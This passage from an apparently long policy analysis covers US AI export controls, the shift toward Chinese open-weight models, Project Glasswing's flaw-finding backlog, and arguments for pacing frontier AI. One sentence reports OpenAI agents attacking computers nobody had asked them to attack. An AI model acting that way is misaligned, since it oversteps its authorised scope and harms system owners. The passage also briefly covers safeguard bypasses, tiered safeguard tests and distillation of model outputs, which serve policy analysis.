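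Labs can also stockpile a model's answers, so short, unpredictable blocks encourage faster copying. Fable 5 was on the market for only three days before the block. A lab that was distilling it and expected another block would collect as many answers as possible as soon as Anthropic released the next model, and it could keep them whatever the US government did later.

### Did June drive customers to Chinese models?

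OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

Almost all of that rise must have come before the June block, because Graylin and Rosenwasser published their figures on July 1, only 19 days after the block began. If the share had risen steadily since late 2024, those 19 days would account for about 2 of the 59 percentage points. They don't say when in 2026 the 61% was measured, so it may predate the block.

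The percentages also measure different things. The first is a share of all traffic, measured in tokens, and the second is a share of the top models' traffic only. If the top models handled 60% of all traffic and Chinese models outside that group handled none, a 61% share of the group's traffic would be about 37% of the total.

Price makes the shift look even larger. If Chinese models cost one-fourteenth as much per token as American ones, customers who spent 10% of their money on Chinese models would get 61% of their tokens from them. The price difference varies widely between models, but Chinese models could supply most of the tokens customers use while receiving a small share of their spending.

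OpenRouter's customers are also atypical. They chose a service that makes switching easy, and the figures exclude customers with direct contracts, such as a bank that buys from Anthropic.

Price also seems to influence which models American companies choose. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the chairs' examples.

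The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Their explanation for the trend doesn't depend on export controls. If fear of losing access were the main cause, foreign companies should have switched much faster than American ones after June 12, but no published figures separate the two groups.

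The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Two days after the block began, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches, and the launch of GLM-5.2, as responses to Washington.

As with GLM-5.2, that can be true only of the models' marketing and timing. An advertisement also shows what the seller thinks customers want, which may differ from what they buy. Graylin and Rosenwasser's other examples, such as Singapore's national model, which is also based on Qwen, must also have been under way before June.

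Even a large shift to Chinese models would not speed up Chinese labs by the same amount. When a customer runs an open model on its own machines or through an American host, the Chinese lab may earn nothing. Paid use of the lab's own service brings in money for chips and staff and shows the lab where its model fails. No source reports how much paid use has moved to Chinese labs because of lost trust in American suppliers, so we can't tell whether that loss of trust speeds up Chinese hacking models.

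Woodward and Rogoyski's argument about dependent states has a similar limit. They show convincingly that Washington can withdraw a model without notice, which is enough to justify having a back-up. But it is too early, only two months after the events they describe, to show that many governments have left American suppliers. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. That is some evidence that attitudes are changing, but governments take years to move large public contracts.

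### The value of being able to change course

Fixed rules on AI can go out of date quickly. The 2025 rule on model weights would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, because training them took less computing power than the rule's threshold. Officials who can send a letter the same day can respond to a danger that no one foresaw when writing the rules.

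Withdrawing a mistaken order is also better than keeping it. The June block had already damaged trust by June 30, and another month would have damaged it further. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the withdrawal "good news". A government that feared looking inconsistent might keep bad controls for years.

These are good reasons to let officials change their decisions, but officials can do that and still disclose their criteria. A central bank can change interest rates at every meeting, and people can still plan because they know roughly what it responds to.

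Anthropic has proposed something similar for flaws in safeguards. Its proposal would score each flaw on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The score could change within a day as testers learned more, but the criteria would stay the same.

Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first of these criteria because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic wrote the criteria after its own dispute, and they unsurprisingly support its side. Kahn also points out that Anthropic's initial partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google but did not include OpenAI. CAISI would be a better judge of the scores than the companies whose products are at stake.

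### Rhodium's middle path

Rhodium Group expects American policy towards China to stay between strict enforcement and open trade, and warns that this middle course has its own drawbacks. It expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance, and the stakes to rise as AI does more of the work of developing new AI systems.

Strict controls and open trade both need time to work. Strict controls reduce a rival's computing power only if they stay in place until its existing chips are outdated, and open trade makes a rival dependent only if it trusts the supply enough to stop building its own chips. A government that keeps switching may get neither benefit, because the rival stocks up whenever sales resume and keeps investing in its own chips in case sales stop again.

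A steady middle path that allowed some sales might still give the United States an advantage in computing power between those in Rhodium's two scenarios, which would slow Chinese labs more than open trade would. Rhodium did not calculate this case, however. If a divided government also failed to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals, the American advantage could be smaller than in either scenario.

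## What is a lead of a few months worth to defenders?

A lead helps defenders only to the extent that they fix flaws in their software before attackers get equally good tools. Some companies that fix their own software have used the lead well. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fixed only a small fraction of the flaws AI has found in it, so a longer lead would help them little unless fixes also sped up.

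### Why a delay can matter

Suppose defenders use a restricted model in April to find a flaw, and an open model that could find the same flaw comes out in August. If everyone has installed a patch by then, a rival can't use the open model to exploit that flaw. Each new model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders have to repeat this with every generation.

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders. It repeats advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and to use AI for defence. The basics include safer default settings, a second login check besides the password, and thorough logs. These measures protect a network even if a particular software fix arrives late.

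### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is an attempt to use this kind of lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

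By October the count was far higher, with Anthropic reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

Outsiders can't check most of this. The public catalogue of software flaws gained only 93,450 entries from all sources between January and early November, probably in part because a company can fix flaws in its own service without telling anyone. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

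### Found faster than fixed

More of the record is public for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in this software. On November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added about 215 findings a day, while the number of fixes rose by one every four days.

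The ledger misses some repairs. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found 442 catalogue entries it could credit to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But even if developers have repaired all 442, that is only about 1% of the findings.

The backlog also looks more dangerous than it is. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws. But the same few volunteers still have to spend time on false alarms, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

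Most of the delay comes before a maintainer hears of the flaw, because people first have to check what the model found. By early September, five months after the project began, fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer. GLM-5.3, an open model with a similar ability to build complete exploits, had come out in August, so the lead ended before maintainers knew about most of these findings.

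An attacker with GLM-5.3 would still have to find the same flaws. Finding the same flaw twice may not be rare, since the ledger had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates by November, up from two in September. Garrity had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to discover them.

### Patching times against the lag

Serious open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws Anthropic had reported by then. The average presumably covers only those 75, so the true average is probably longer.

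Users then have to install the patch. Anthropic says this often takes a long time but gives no measurement. The software industry's rules for publishing flaws are a rough substitute for one. People who find a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users can update.

A flaw patched in two weeks and installed 45 days later is closed after 59 days, or about two months. One that takes the full 90 days to patch is closed after 135 days, or about 4.4 months. Subtracting these times from AISI's range for the lag shows how long defenders can keep finding flaws and still close them before open models catch up:

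| Lag | Time left if repair takes 2 months | Time left if repair takes 4.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | none |
| 5.5 months | 3.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 2.6 months |

These figures assume that maintainers heard about each flaw at once, but most did not. They also assume that everyone updates within 45 days, although some organisations take much longer or never update.

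Installing patches slowly is becoming more dangerous, too. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and models are getting better at turning a known flaw into an exploit. An organisation that hasn't updated can be exposed to attack from the day the patch appears, however far ahead the best American models are.

VulnCheck so far knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 flaws, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But early repairs could also explain the low number, and some attacks go unnoticed. Attackers also may not need new flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski write that basic failings still account for most successful break-ins, and that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Ordinary maintenance protects against those weaknesses much better than a lead in finding new flaws does.

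### Who gets the head start

In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*). In October it widened a separate programme for security professionals, with three levels of access.

Anthropic tested the access levels with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users with the basic defensive level. At the next level, for teams that test networks with the owner's permission, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. A developer can therefore give some defenders nearly all of a model's abilities while keeping its attack skills from the public, if it can tell the two groups apart.

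Many defenders would gain little even if they got access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe poorly funded organisations with old systems, which face better-equipped attackers but can't make use of AI tools themselves. A small hospital benefits when its software supplier uses Mythos, but only once someone at the hospital installs the resulting update.

When a control shuts out allied defenders, they lose part of the lead it creates. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 136 days after Mythos 5, the model it matched in AISI's tests. The June block kept allied defenders from using Mythos 5 for at least 27 of those days, about a fifth of the total, and probably delayed Chinese labs by less than two days. Allied defenders had other models to fall back on, but the block still hurt them more than it helped.

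### Does denying access distract from repair?

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that governments and companies have limited money and attention, so whatever they spend on keeping strong models from attackers they can't spend on patching and stronger systems. The protection from access limits is also temporary. The article, published on June 29, predicted an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year, and in August GLM-5.3 could already build exploits about as well as Mythos.

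Its best evidence of neglect is the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. That shows the government gives resilience a low priority, but not that export controls are the reason. Without export controls, BIS's licensing officers would not be patching hospital computers instead. Export controls more plausibly compete with resilience for attention. Officials and Anthropic's executives spent much of June arguing about one bypass in Fable 5.

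The article also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, so one could still argue that restriction and repair work better together. Woodward and Rogoyski, for example, recommend guaranteed access for allies and steady investment in basic security as parts of one strategy.

A simple formula shows why. Let *L* be the lead in months, *D* the months it takes to patch a flaw and install the repair, and *R* the number of flaws that defenders can handle each month. The number they close in time is then

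*R* × (*L* − *D*)

Cutting a month from *D* helps defenders as much as adding a month to *L*. Defenders can shorten *D* themselves, without waiting to see whether export controls work. But if *D* is two months, they can gain at most two months this way, while strict chip enforcement might add three to seven months to *L* after two years.

A longer lead is worth little when *R* is small. At the ledger's recent pace of about eight fixes a month, defenders would fix about 25 more flaws in three extra months, out of tens of thousands of findings. *R* can be much higher when companies repair their own code. Anthropic's business customers used one of its tools to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, with a model that was already on general sale. Paying more people to check reports and write patches for open-source projects would make any lead more valuable.

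### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Some people instead want a lead so that American labs can go more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI was advancing dangerously fast because it had begun to help build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models become critically powerful would greatly reduce the risk.

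Export controls matter here because a country can slow down without falling behind only if it has a lead or its rival slows down too. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if export controls gave the United States a two-year lead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He added that the plan might be futile.

Amodei (2026) took a similar position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a general halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants Washington to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei backs three bills to tighten those controls.

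As Mowshowitz summarizes his view, Amodei thinks the current lead is large enough for the US to take reasonable precautions without waiting for China. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable freeze that includes China.

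Between those extremes, the answer depends on how well the controls work. Suppose American labs run at three quarters of their present speed for a year, which delays their models by three months. If Chinese labs keep moving at 1.2 times the present American speed, the lead in hacking shrinks from 5.5 months to 0.1 (5.5 + (0.75 − 1.2) × 12). If strict chip enforcement slows Chinese labs by 10% to 25%, 1.5 to 3.7 months of the lead remain. This matters to defenders because they get no early access without a lead.

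The plan's weakness is that nobody has measured the 10% to 25%. American labs would slow down immediately, but the effect of the rule on rented chips may not be visible until late 2027. If the US government relied on that effect and it never came, the lead could be gone before anyone was sure the rule had failed.

The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace if American labs slowed down. They would probably slow somewhat too, even without tighter export controls, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. A modest American slowdown would then be safer than the calculation suggests, and the case for tightening the controls first would be weaker.

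Others doubt that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls that claim "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. In a September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing's first reaction was hostile, and its commerce ministry rejected the essay, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. President Trump also attacked the proposed slowdown, calling it a conspiracy that helps China, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

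Controls could therefore make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, even though Amodei wants both. But the controls have not ruled out all cooperation. In September, with chip controls in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
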